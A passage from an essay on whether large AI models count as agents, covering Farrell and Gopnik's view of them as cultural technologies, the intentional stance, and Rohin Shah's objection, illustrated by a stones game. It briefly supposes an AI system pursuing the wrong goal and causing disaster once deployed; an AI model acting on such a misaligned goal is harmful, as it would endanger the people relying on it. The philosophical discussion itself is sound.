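*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to see large AI models primarily as agents. It groups these models with writing, libraries and internet search, which let people use information that others have created, and with markets and bureaucracies, which condense huge amounts of information into something usable, such as a price. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants through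 a machine. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on this work, calls it a "category error" to see large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

Farrell and colleagues set a stricter standard for agency than Kenton's test. They say that humans and other animals act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and then design new goals. A search product could change its plan after a failed booking without inventing a goal of its own. They accept that an artificial system could in principle have all these abilities, but in March 2025 they considered existing systems very far from having them.

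The view of search engines as cultural technologies fits a ranking formula well. It also accounts for the fact, omitted by the formal tests, that much of a search engine's information comes from the people who wrote the pages and clicked on the links. But a system can be both a cultural technology and an agent. A human travel agent, for example, gives customers information that other people have collected and also books their hotels. The argument that these systems are cultural technologies rather than agents is more convincing for a model that only produces text than for a product that uses such a model to make phone calls and reservations.

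### Whether prediction is enough

Another response is to ask when describing something as an agent predicts its behaviour well, rather than whether it is one. In an online discussion of the intentional stance, some participants held that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system "is" an agent. Another replied that limits on what people can know don't show that there is no fact, just as never being certain that the sky is blue wouldn't mean that it has no colour.

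That reply works against anyone who infers from our uncertainty that there are no facts about agency, but not against Abel and colleagues, whose argument is about choices that even a fully informed observer would have to make.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem in the same discussion. Shah mostly agreed that the intentional stance explains what people mean by an agent, but denied that arguments about AI risk could be based on it. Those arguments say that an AI system will do something new and disastrous once people deploy it, and the usual reason given is that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, all of that behaviour comes from situations without a disaster. Past success therefore gives no reason to expect the same description to predict well in a situation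 where it implies a disaster. Shah thought the arguments needed something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour of AI systems, or evidence about what training tends to produce.

One participant answered that people could also require the description to predict well in new situations. They agreed this would take further assumptions about how the system works, but thought the intentional stance still clarified what those assumptions had to explain.

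Shah's objection seems right. In the stones game, the look-ahead program and the table make identical moves with up to 21 stones, so we can predict both perfectly by assuming that they play to win. With 22 stones, a program that plays to win should take two. The look-ahead program does, but the table has no entry for 22. Anyone who had read the two programs would have known about this difference in advance, but no record of earlier games could have revealed it.
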